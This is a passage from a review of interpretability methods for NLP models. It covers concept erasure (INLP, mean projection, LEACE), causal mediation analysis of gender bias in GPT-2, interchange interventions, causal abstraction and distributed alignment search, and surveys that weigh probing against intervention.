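Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb a probability of 8% on average. Setting the blank to "inside" raised this by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. Setting the blank to "outside" lowered the probability by no more than two points, which was within the margin of error, but the probability was already low enough to leave little room for improvement. In the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the error by up to 16 points. Neither edit had a significant effect on sentences where both nouns had the same number, or on sentences without a relative clause. Edits along random directions did not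 produce the predicted pattern.

Probes detected clause boundaries accurately at every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verbs as grammar predicts. This is stronger evidence than amnesic probing provides, because general damage to a vector would probably also raise errors in sentences where a misplaced boundary would not cause them. Directions learned from one type of relative clause had a similar but weaker effect on other types.

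The edit may be too strong. The researchers used α = 4, which would move the vector in the example above from (2, 1) to (−4, −7). The trends were similar at other strengths, but an edited vector may still be unlike anything the network would compute by itself. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using an activation that the network computed on another input. Ravfogel and colleagues added that null results from linear edits should be interpreted more cautiously than positive ones, because BERT's later layers are not linear.

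*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used gradients, as Giulianelli and colleagues had, but edited the vectors until a probe's output matched a chosen grammatical structure as closely as possible. It tested ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", which can continue with "were" if she saw both, or with "was" if the sentence has two separate clauses. Because either reading is correct, the experiment can compare two edits that should push the prediction in opposite directions, which helps rule out general damage to the vectors as the cause of a change.

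The choice of probe made a large difference. One kind predicted how far apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree, and another predicted how deep each word is. Editing distances shifted BERT's choice of verb in the expected direction across many layers, while editing depths had no consistent effect. Probes with two or three layers worked better than linear ones, which is some evidence against the view that simple probes are the safest guide to what a network uses.

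Tucker and colleagues ran the same tests on a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. For example, it had to identify who was desperate in "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge". The probes detected grammatical structure well in the model's representations, but no edit had a consistent effect on its answers. The researchers suggested that this version may not use the syntax the probes detect, but said they couldn't prove it. Alternatively, the edits may have changed only features that the probes use but the model doesn't.

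### Retraining a network to forget

*CausaLM*, by Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), instead changes the network's weights. Its running example is a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. If articles about a certain politician contain harsh adjectives, it is hard to tell whether the classifier responds to the adjectives or to the politician. Rewriting each article to be about someone else, with everything else unchanged, would show which, but this is very hard to do automatically.

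Feder and colleagues instead trained a second copy of BERT to represent the text without the concept. They penalised the copy whenever a classifier could detect the concept, much as Ravichander and colleagues had done with the letter *c*. Other training tasks preserved related concepts, which the researchers chose from a diagram of their causal assumptions. They then estimated the concept's effect by comparing the task classifier's predictions from the original and altered representations. They checked these estimates against the effect of changing the text itself, using datasets they had built in which some texts had hand-made counterfactual versions.

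Amnesic probing has no known right answer to compare with, so this check is a real advantage, as is the explicit list of concepts to preserve. The drawback, as in the letter experiment, is that retraining produces a different network, and the comparison doesn't show which layer of the original carried the information. *CausaLM* is better suited to testing how a concept in the text affects a classifier than how a particular vector affects the rest of a given network.

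### Correlated properties

All these methods rely on a classifier to identify the property, and the classifier may pick up something else. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) turned this problem into a formal argument against INLP and adversarial training, the technique behind CausaLM. They imagined a network whose vectors have one coordinate for a person's profession and one for gender. A classifier predicts profession from the first coordinate alone, so it doesn't use gender.

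If profession and gender are correlated in the training data, a gender probe will tend to give some weight to profession. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the gender coordinate predicts gender perfectly. The kind of probe they studied is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. If profession helps to separate the hardest cases, a boundary that also depends on profession has a wider gap.

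Using the earlier numbers, let the coordinates be (profession, gender) and let the probe's direction be the slanted (0.6, 0.8). One projection changes the profession coordinate to 0.64 × profession − 0.48 × gender. The classifier's answer depends only on the sign of this coordinate, so it changes for a person at (1, 2), who moves to (−0.32, 0.24), but not for a person with the same profession at (1, −2), who moves to (1.6, −1.2). Accuracy falls, and an amnesic probing experiment would wrongly suggest that the classifier used gender.

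The controls in amnesic probing don't reliably detect this mistake. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few random directions will probably miss the profession coordinate, so removing them does little harm. And if gender takes only two values, the retrained layer can use the restored gender labels to undo the mixture and recover the original profession coordinate. Both controls would then support a false conclusion. Elazar and colleagues had warned that the removed features might merely correlate with the property, and advised caution about causal interpretations.

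Kumar and colleagues also proved that repeated projections keep shrinking the vectors and can eventually destroy all the information in them. On real and synthetic datasets, INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. Adversarial training did not fully remove the concept.

### Smaller edits and a rerun of amnesic probing

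Later methods reduced the damage by removing fewer directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) proposed mean projection, which removes the direction that joins the average vectors of two classes. On gendered word vectors, one projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relationships between words less.

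Belrose and colleagues gave this approach a firmer mathematical basis in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. If every class has the same average vector, then any weighted sum of the coordinates also has the same average in every class, and no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vectors. It is enough, then, to remove the covariance between the vectors and the labels. LEACE does this with

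x′ = x − Σ^½ P (Σ^½)⁺ (x − μ),

where μ is the average vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector, rescales the space so that all directions vary equally, picks out the part that covaries with the label, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes it, LEACE makes the smallest expected squared change of any linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that achieves this protection. For a property with two values, it removes at most one direction.

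LEACE doesn't solve the problem of correlated properties. If profession predicts gender, no edit can stop every linear probe from predicting gender while leaving the profession coordinate unchanged. A later variant, SPLINCE, preserves the representation's covariance with the main task while still blocking linear probes, which helps if the experimenter knows what to preserve. Non-linear traces of the removed property also remain. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced INLP's linear probes with small neural networks and used their gradients to edit the vectors, but such a method can only remove what its own probes detect.

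*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the original experiment with all three removal methods, for dependency labels and the two kinds of part of speech. Fokkens and Sommerauer had also co-written the paper on mean projection, so they had some stake in the outcome. In each cell below, the first figure is word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, and the second is accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The word was not masked, and BERT's accuracy before any edit was again 94%.

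| Removal method | Dependency label (%) | Fine part of speech (%) | Coarse part of speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, rerun | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, two of the three original results were not replicated, because random removal did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this mainly to chance factors in INLP's training, which led it to remove more directions than in the original study. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property did more damage than random removal in all three cases. The same was true when the word was hidden. In that setting, removing dependency labels with LEACE left 48.2% accuracy, compared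 with 56.5% for random removal, whereas the original study had found no difference.

The results therefore still support the original conclusion that BERT uses these three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points in the original study and by 7 with LEACE, so most of the original drop came from damage to other information. Dependency labels seemed the most important of the three properties in the original study, but with the newer methods fine part of speech does. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% for every property with both newer methods, but only to 87% for dependency labels with INLP.

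The rerun left out named entities and phrase boundaries because the original data was unavailable, so it can't test the claim that probe accuracy is unrelated to importance. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues argued that these properties would have added little, since INLP had not produced clear results for them. That is fair for phrase boundaries, where a gentler edit would probably have no effect either, but less so for named entities, where removal had lowered the model's accuracy by about 11 points, compared with fewer than two for random removal. The published figures also come from a single run, though the researchers said other runs gave similar results.

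Smaller edits also make the random control easier to pass. Removing 12 to 45 random directions from BERT's 768 lowers performance by less than half a point, so removing almost any property related to word choice would lower it more. A harder test would compare part of speech with an equally decodable property that correlates with it, such as word frequency or position in the sentence.

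## Experiments that swap activations between inputs

The edits described so far start from a labelled property. Researchers can also start from a part of the network, such as a single neuron (one of the numbers in a layer's vector), and change it to see what happens. The simplest change is ablation, which usually means setting the neuron to zero.

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ablated neurons in translation networks much like the ones Belinkov had probed. They trained several networks and ranked each neuron by how closely its activity matched that of some neuron in another network, on the theory that several networks would learn the same thing only if it was useful. In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked neurons out of 500 lowered BLEU, a standard 100-point score for similarity to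 human translations, by 15 to 20 points, compared with two or three for the 50 lowest-ranked. They also set a few neurons to values typical of a different tense, number or gender. This changed past tense to present in up to 67% of cases, but the best success rates for number and gender were only 37% and 21%.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, zeroed each of a language model's 1,300 neurons in turn and tested subject-verb agreement each time. Only two neurons consistently mattered in the hardest sentences, where a noun of the opposite number stands between subject and verb. Zeroing neuron 776 lowered accuracy on sentences with plural subjects, such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", from 92% to 48%, about chance. Zeroing neuron 988 lowered accuracy on the matching sentences with singular subjects from 87%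 to 54%.

When the verb came straight after its subject, ablating any single neuron made little difference. The network still needs the subject's number there, so several neurons probably encode it together, and a search that removes one neuron at a time will miss them. A linear probe could indeed decode the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words after the subject. Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value. If a neuron normally ranges from 3 to 5, setting it to zero mostly gives the next layer an input unlike any in training, rather than removing the neuron's information.

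Two papers from 2020 replaced the zero with a value that the network had computed on another input.

### Direct and indirect effects

The first of these experiments used causal mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug treats a disease but gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis splits the drug's total effect into the part that passes through the aspirin (the mediator) and the part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated the components of a neural network as mediators between its input and its output.

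Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that predicts the next word of a text. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the odds of "he" over "she" were 0.14. After "The man said that", the odds were 13.1. The question is how much of this change passes through a given component.

Write y(a, b) for the odds when the network reads prompt a but one component takes the value it has on prompt b. The three effects are then:

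total effect = y(new, new) / y(old, old) − 1

indirect effect = y(old, new) / y(old, old) − 1

direct effect = y(new, old) / y(old, old) − 1

For the nurse prompt, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the original prompt but gives the component the value it takes under the changed prompt. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the prompt but holds the component at its original value. Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over many prompts.

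Here is an invented case with smaller numbers:

| Prompt the network reads | Where the component's value comes from | Odds of "he" over "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.1 | |
| New | New | 0.5 | Total: 4 |
| Old | New | 0.15 | Indirect: 0.5 |
| New | Old | 0.4 | Direct: 3 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 3.5, rather than the total effect of 4, because swapping the component's value raises the odds by 0.05 when the network reads the old prompt but by 0.1 (from 0.4 to 0.5) when it reads the new one. The indirect effect includes only the first increase. The extra 0.05, divided by the starting odds of 0.1, is the missing 0.5. This difference between the prompts could arise if, for instance, a later neuron responds only when it receives both the component's signal and another signal from the changed word. If the swap raised the odds by the same amount under both prompts,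 the two effects would sum to the total.

### Which parts of GPT-2 carried the bias

Vig and colleagues tested neurons with 2,873 prompts, made by putting 169 professions into 17 templates. In the small version of GPT-2, the average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training. The average was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones, which they attributed to stronger stereotypes about women's professions. Ratios can also become very large when the starting odds are close to zero, so a minority of prompts can dominate an average, but the main patterns remained when they repeated the analysis with other measures.

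The experiment swapped neurons only at the position of the profession word. Swapping 4% of the neurons had the same effect as swapping all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in the word vectors or the first layer above them. This concentration is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the network receives the word through its word vector, so swapping the whole vector is the same as changing the word.

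The neurons also depended heavily on each other. The indirect effects of swapping them one at a time summed to only 4.0, while swapping them all together had an indirect effect of 112.3. Ranking neurons by their individual effects could therefore miss some that matter mainly in combination.

The researchers used a different task to study attention heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that determines how much each word draws on the words before it. The small GPT-2 has 144 of them, twelve in each of twelve layers. The prompts were sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A biased model would be more likely to continue this with "was caring" (the nurse) than "was screaming" (the farmer). The intervention changed "she" to "he".

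Swapping ten heads had as much effect as swapping all 144, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 attended directly to the stereotypical candidate, and Vig had already identified it in earlier work from its attention patterns. Heads acted much more independently than neurons. The heads' separate effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total.

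Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the ten match the total partly because the rest cancel out. The main results also come from a selected set of sentences. For the small GPT-2, the researchers kept 87 of 160 sentences, dropping those where the total effect was negative or among the smallest, which raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. In BERT and similar models, which don't predict text from left to right, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under some ways of scoring the continuations but not others.

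The choice of the second input matters as well. "Man" and "nurse" differ in more than gender, since only "nurse" is a job. A neuron that distinguishes job titles from other nouns could show an indirect effect in the profession experiment without encoding gender.

### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural or the reverse ("author" to "authors") and measured the odds of the ungrammatical verb over the grammatical one, using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. Their colleagues included Belinkov, who had worked on the gender study, and Linzen, who organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop.

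When the verb directly followed its subject, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000. A total effect of 2,500 means odds of roughly 50 to 1 in favour of the correct verb for both the singular and the plural subject. Larger models did not show larger effects, although Finlayson and colleagues had expected them to.

The indirect effects fell into two patterns. If the subject and verb were adjacent, the effect of the most important neurons kept growing towards the final layer. If anything separated them, even one adverb, the effect peaked at the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero. Another model, Transformer-XL, had the same two patterns. A third, XLNet, had only one. The researchers conjectured that this was because XLNet is trained on words in many different orders.

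They interpreted the two patterns as two mechanisms for agreement. This fits the finding of Lakretz and colleagues that a pair of neurons mattered only at a distance, but a curve of effects by layer doesn't show what the neurons compute. The results for XLNet are also hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for all structures. Such a mechanism should make the same neurons important throughout, but XLNet's structures shared fewer important neurons than those of the other models. In GPT-2, structures that linguists would call similar shared more neurons, although the published comparison uses the layer where the match was best.

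Swapping attention heads gave no consistent results. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reported that causal studies of whether different constructions share a mechanism had still largely not explored attention heads.

### Testing a network against an algorithm

Mediation analysis measures how much a component matters without requiring a hypothesis about what it computes. The other 2020 paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), was presented at that year's BlackboxNLP workshop and started with such a hypothesis. It tested whether BERT uses a particular algorithm to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

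Their dataset has 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with one word more general than the other. Flowers are plants, so "the children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants". With "not", the entailment reverses, and "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers". The dataset contains 1,202 pairs with "not" and 1,476 without.

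A BERT model trained on a standard inference dataset got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, evidently because it ignored the negation. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it scored 90% on other negated pairs whose swapped words had not appeared in that training.

A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Work out the relation between the two words, which is either forward (flowers to plants) or reverse (plants to flowers).
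2. If the sentences contain "not", flip the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is forward and "neutral" if it is reverse.

If BERT follows this algorithm, it should store the relation between the words somewhere and use it to compute the answer. Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT might store this relation: the vectors at each of its twelve layers for the first sentence's word, the second sentence's word, and a marker at the start of the input that BERT uses for its final answer.

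They first tried linear probes, which predicted the relation with high accuracy and high selectivity at 34 of the 36 places, all except the first two layers of the marker. They trained and tested the probes on the same examples, so the accuracy may be somewhat inflated, although the random-label control should catch simple memorising. Taken at face value, the probes suggest that the relation is available almost everywhere, but this gives little evidence of where BERT uses it.

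The researchers then introduced the interchange intervention. It needs a base example and a source example, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on the source, for instance a pair where "pugs" in the first sentence becomes "dogs" in the second, and record the vector at the chosen place. The relation is forward.
2. Run the network on the base, for instance a negated pair where "trees" becomes "elms". The relation is reverse, "not" flips it, and the correct answer is "entailment".
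3. Run the base again, but replace the vector at the chosen place with the one from the source, and let the later layers carry on from there.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. The relation is now forward, "not" flips it to reverse, and the algorithm answers "neutral".
5. Check whether the network also answers "neutral".

If the base and the source have the same relation, the swap should leave the answer unchanged under the hypothesized algorithm, so a changed answer is evidence against the hypothesis. Ablation can't test this because it doesn't insert a value from a second input. AI safety researchers call the same operation activation patching. Causal tracing, path patching and causal scrubbing are later variations on it.

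Testing all 36 places fully would have taken too much computing time, so the researchers ran partial tests and picked the third layer's vector for the second sentence's word. They ran about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples, and searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, together 9% of the dataset.

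The probes found the relation almost everywhere and in nearly all examples, while the swaps confirmed the algorithm at only one place and for small groups. Part of the difference is that the swap test was strict. A single failed swap between two examples kept them out of the same group, and the group of 98 passed about 9,500 swaps. The search was also approximate, and Geiger and colleagues stressed that BERT might follow the algorithm on larger groups or at other places.

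They calculated that if swaps had flipped the answer at random, a group larger than 20 would almost never have appeared. That rules out pure chance, but not the more plausible possibility that a swap transfers the word itself, with later layers then working out its relation to the word in the first sentence. The vector at the second sentence's word surely encodes something about which word it is. Among examples with closely related words, transferring the word could produce the same answers as transferring the relation, and the largest group involved only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words.

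### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected these swaps to a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z.

For example, the base could be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). If we replace x + y in the algorithm with its value from the source, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network does what the hypothesis says, copying the vector at the chosen location from the source to the base should also change its output to 12.

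One successful swap isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis, because a rival algorithm that adds y and z first would also predict 12 (1 + 5 + 6). If the source is (4, 5, 7) instead, the original hypothesis still predicts 12, but the rival predicts 13. The researchers therefore required the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs and every variable in the algorithm.

The general definition needs a translation τ, which takes states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

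τ(network's state after intervention i on input x) = algorithm's state after intervention τ(i) on input τ(x)

for every input and every intervention that the translation covers. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. In the version that Geiger and colleagues used, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own separate set of neurons.

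Causal abstraction, defined this way, is a stronger claim than an indirect effect because it requires the location to influence the output as x + y would, whatever z is. An indirect effect shows only that the location has some influence.

The researchers tested it on an artificial dataset of sentence pairs with several interacting quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT classified 88% of new pairs correctly, while an LSTM that had memorised its training data got 46% right. By swapping activations, the researchers found that BERT partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the labels, but they found no such structure in the LSTM. One would hope for this result from a good method, since only BERT could do the task.

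Because real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy:

interchange accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps.

This number is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the word-relation task, if half of the swaps are between examples with the same relation, the algorithm predicts no change for those swaps. A vector that the network ignores would then score 50%.

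### Learning what to swap

These experiments assumed that a variable lives in a particular set of neurons or in a whole vector. But Elazar, Ravfogel and others had found grammatical properties along directions that span many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a tiny network to show how much this difference matters.

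The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Two neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. For (1, 1), the neurons are (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88. The other three sums are below 1.3.

Suppose we think that h₁ stores the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input should change the output to "true". On the base input, the neurons have values (−0.34, 0.94). Replacing h₁ with its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The hypothesis fails, even though the network does store the two inputs separately, along rotated axes.

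The remedy is to swap only the part of the vector that lies in the right subspace:

new h = h_base + P (h_source − h_base),

where P projects onto the subspace. For the first input, the subspace is the direction (0.94, 0.34). The source and base vectors differ by exactly (0.94, 0.34), so the new vector is (0.60, 1.28) and the network answers "true", as predicted.

We know the rotation in this example, but distributed alignment search, the method Geiger and colleagues proposed, learns it. The researcher specifies an algorithm and how many dimensions each variable should have. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until swaps in the rotated space change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

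On the word-relation dataset, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace of BERT's vectors with 100% interchange accuracy. Three years earlier, swapping whole vectors had confirmed the algorithm only for small groups of inputs. Searching for the right subspace seems to have helped a lot, although the researchers had also retrained BERT.

Closer analysis, however, showed that the subspace consisted of two parts, each representing the identity of one of the words. BERT had not stored the relation there. Swapping the subspace transferred both word identities, and later layers could then compute the relation from them. Swapping a stored relation would produce the same output, so even a perfect score could not establish whether the subspace contained the relation or only the information needed to compute it.

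In another of the paper's experiments, the variable passed this check. The researchers trained a small network to determine whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, that is, whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). Distributed alignment search again reached 100%, and the subspace for w = x could not be split into representations of w and x. This is good evidence that the network had already compared w and x by that point.

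### How swaps can mislead

The network computes each swapped vector itself, but a swap may still put the network as a whole into a state that no input would cause. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found one neuron for singular subjects and another for plural subjects. If we copied only the plural neuron's activation from "the boys near the car" into "the boy near the car", the two neurons would encode a singular and a plural subject at the same time. No normal sentence has this effect, so we might learn little from the network's response about how it handles real sentences.

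Swapping a subspace goes a step further, because the result can be a single vector that the network never produces. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this can create an illusion of understanding. Their concern is easiest to see in an invented layer with two coordinates:

- The first coordinate is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- The second is always 0. If it rose to 1, the network would choose a plural verb, but no input ever makes it rise.

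The network gets the subject's number another way. Swapping the whole vector from a plural sentence, (1, 0), into a singular one, (−1, 0), therefore has no effect, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Swapping only along the diagonal direction (1, 1) does have an effect. The two vectors differ by (2, 0), and the projection of this difference onto the diagonal is (1, 1), so the new vector is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the network switches to a plural verb.

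The swap changes the output because it uses differences in an inactive coordinate to change a second coordinate, which affects the output but is normally the same for every input. Someone who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that the diagonal stores the subject's number. A search for directions that produce the predicted outputs is quite likely to find such a combination of coordinates if one exists. In this example, swapping the whole vector exposes the problem.

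In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, who had co-written the paper on distributed alignment search, and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues had defined "illusion" so broadly that it also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the illusions in their experiments came from how they had trained and evaluated the subspaces. The first point is reasonable. A learned direction in a real network will nearly always include some component that later layers ignore, and this alone doesn't make the explanation wrong. But the invented example shows a real possibility, whether or not it is called an illusion, and high interchange accuracy alone doesn't rule it out.

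Distributed alignment search uses a learned rotation to translate between network and algorithm, but the 2023 paper's definition of a swap allows any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) raises the more general objection that researchers can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network if they don't restrict this function.

To see why, suppose the network in the addition example adds three numbers correctly and gives every input a different vector. An unrestricted function can recover the input from the vector and map it to the value of x + y, y + z, or any other variable. After a swap, the function has to turn the new combination of values back into a vector, and it can use any of the infinitely many vectors that make the rest of the network output the predicted sum. Both algorithms would then score 100%, so we couldn't tell from the swaps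 which one the network uses.

This is much the same problem that Pimentel and colleagues found with powerful probes. Restricting the translation to rotations avoids it but assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, so distributed alignment search could miss a variable stored in some other form. An interchange accuracy of 95% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of translation the researchers allowed and how well the same search would have done for a rival algorithm or an untrained network.

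## What surveys advised and what reviewers asked for

By the end of 2021, researchers could choose from several kinds of intervention to test whether a network used a property, but it is less clear whether anyone expected them to use one. A conference can make an intervention experiment a written condition of publication, a survey can recommend one, and reviewers can come to expect one without a written rule. Survey advice is the easiest of these to trace, because surveys are public and ACL conferences keep most of their reviews confidential.

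### Five surveys

In the year of the first BlackboxNLP workshop, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) called probing the most common way to find out what a network had learned about language and made it the main subject of the opening chapter. The survey had no separate chapter on interventions. Studies that erased neurons or whole words, including the ablation of translation networks by Bau and colleagues, appeared near the end under "Other methods", next to work on formal languages and experiments in which people had to spot the odd word out.

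Belinkov and Glass warned that a network may capture information without using it. In one of their examples, a translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, a classifier correctly predicted tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the finished translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that the network lost some of the information while producing the translation. This is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the correct translations depended on the information the classifier had found. In another example, Cífka and Bojar compared several translation systems and found that the sentence vectors of the better systems tended to do worse on classification tasks.

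In their survey, Belinkov and Glass wrote that most of this work measured correlation, that a measure of causation might be missing, and that methods from causal inference might help. The only intervention they discussed at this point was by Giulianelli and colleagues, who had used a probe to correct a language model's state. They criticized the study for not reporting how the correction affected the model's general performance, an effect Belinkov described as small in his later review. The gaps in the field they listed at the end included that probing had become standard practice although researchers had neither a theory of it nor enough evidence about how the probe's task relates to the network's own.

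Two years later the advice was firmer, partly because probing results had begun to conflict. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT. One group of researchers had found that basic grammatical information appears early in the network, while another found that probes for part of speech did best on the middle layers. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, did worse than BERT with one method of extracting grammatical trees and better with another.

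Probing results also conflicted with BERT's behaviour. Probes for named entities scored well, but when researchers replaced the names in a task about which expressions refer to the same thing, 85% of BERT's predictions changed. This suggests that BERT may not represent names as a general category. Probes also found a great deal of syntax in BERT, yet in another study its predictions stayed the same when the experimenter shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. Rogers and colleagues suggested that BERT might have learned syntax incompletely, or that its tasks might not require syntax. They thought the second explanation more likely, because extra training in grammatical analysis had made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks.

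They therefore recommended finding out what BERT relies on to make predictions, and listed this among the most promising directions for research. They observed that far fewer papers had tried to do this than had tried to find out what BERT "knows". They named amnesic probing, then a few months old, as one way to do it. Another was pruning, which means removing parts of a network to see which are unnecessary.

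But Rogers and colleagues saw limits to interventions. Removing one attention head, like removing one neuron, can mislead if the knowledge is spread across the network or another head holds a copy. The pruning studies they reviewed also had conflicting results. In a translation network, the heads with grammatical or positional functions were the last to be pruned, whereas in BERT the surviving heads included many with no obvious linguistic pattern. Because the two studies used different models and methods, Rogers and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive.

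Belinkov gave the clearest practical advice in his 2021 review of probing. He counted the gap between correlation and causation as one of five problems with the method. The others concerned baselines, the choice of classifier, the choice of datasets, and the restriction to properties researchers have already thought of. He also reported mixed evidence on whether successful probing for a property predicts that the model uses it. Lovering and colleagues had found that a model's predictions agreed more with properties that were easier to extract, as measured by code length. Tamkin and colleagues had found that the features on which probes scored well were not always those that mattered when the model was trained further.

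Belinkov also contrasted Giulianelli and colleagues, who concluded that probes can identify features a model uses, with Elazar and colleagues, who concluded that probes don't always do so. Both conclusions can be true, because a probe can find a feature that the model uses in one case and a feature that it doesn't use in another.

He recommended that researchers measure the probe's complexity if they want to make a claim about how easily a property can be extracted, and intervene if they want to make a claim about whether the model uses it. He added that he was not arguing that every study must run every control. A study that only probes is therefore still acceptable, provided its authors don't claim that the model uses what they found. This seems the right standard, because adding an ablation to a paper about which layer makes tense easiest to read doesn't make the paper more accurate.

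#### Causal inference as the starting point

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) approaches the subject from statistics and is mostly about estimating causal effects from text and making classifiers more reliable. Only part of one chapter covers explaining what a model does. Probing is not discussed separately, and linear classifiers come up there only as the tool INLP uses to remove information.

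Feder and colleagues based their argument for interventions on the fact that researchers can rerun a model with one thing changed, which they can't do with a patient. Suppose a classifier diagnoses patients from their doctors' notes, and we suspect that it responds to the formatting used at a particular hospital. We can give it the same notes in another hospital's format and compare the two predictions. They likened this to a randomised experiment.

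The second text can be hard to write. To turn an American text into a British one, a writer would obviously change "colors" to "colours", but it is less obvious whether "congress" should become "parliament". Turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving everything else the same is harder still. Researchers can avoid rewriting by editing the model's activations, as in two examples cited by Feder and colleagues, the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues and the causal abstraction work by Geiger and colleagues. Feder and colleagues also criticised INLP for ignoring concepts that are correlated with the one it removes. Amir Feder had a stake in this comparison because he had led the work on *CausaLM*, which tries to control for such concepts, but Kumar and colleagues later proved that the problem is real.

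Feder and colleagues ended by urging NLP researchers to state their causal assumptions. They described three that are standard in statistics:

- Ignorability means that nothing that affects the outcome also influences who receives the treatment.
- Positivity means that every case could have received the treatment or gone without it.
- Consistency means that the treatment is the same thing each time, with no hidden versions that have different effects.

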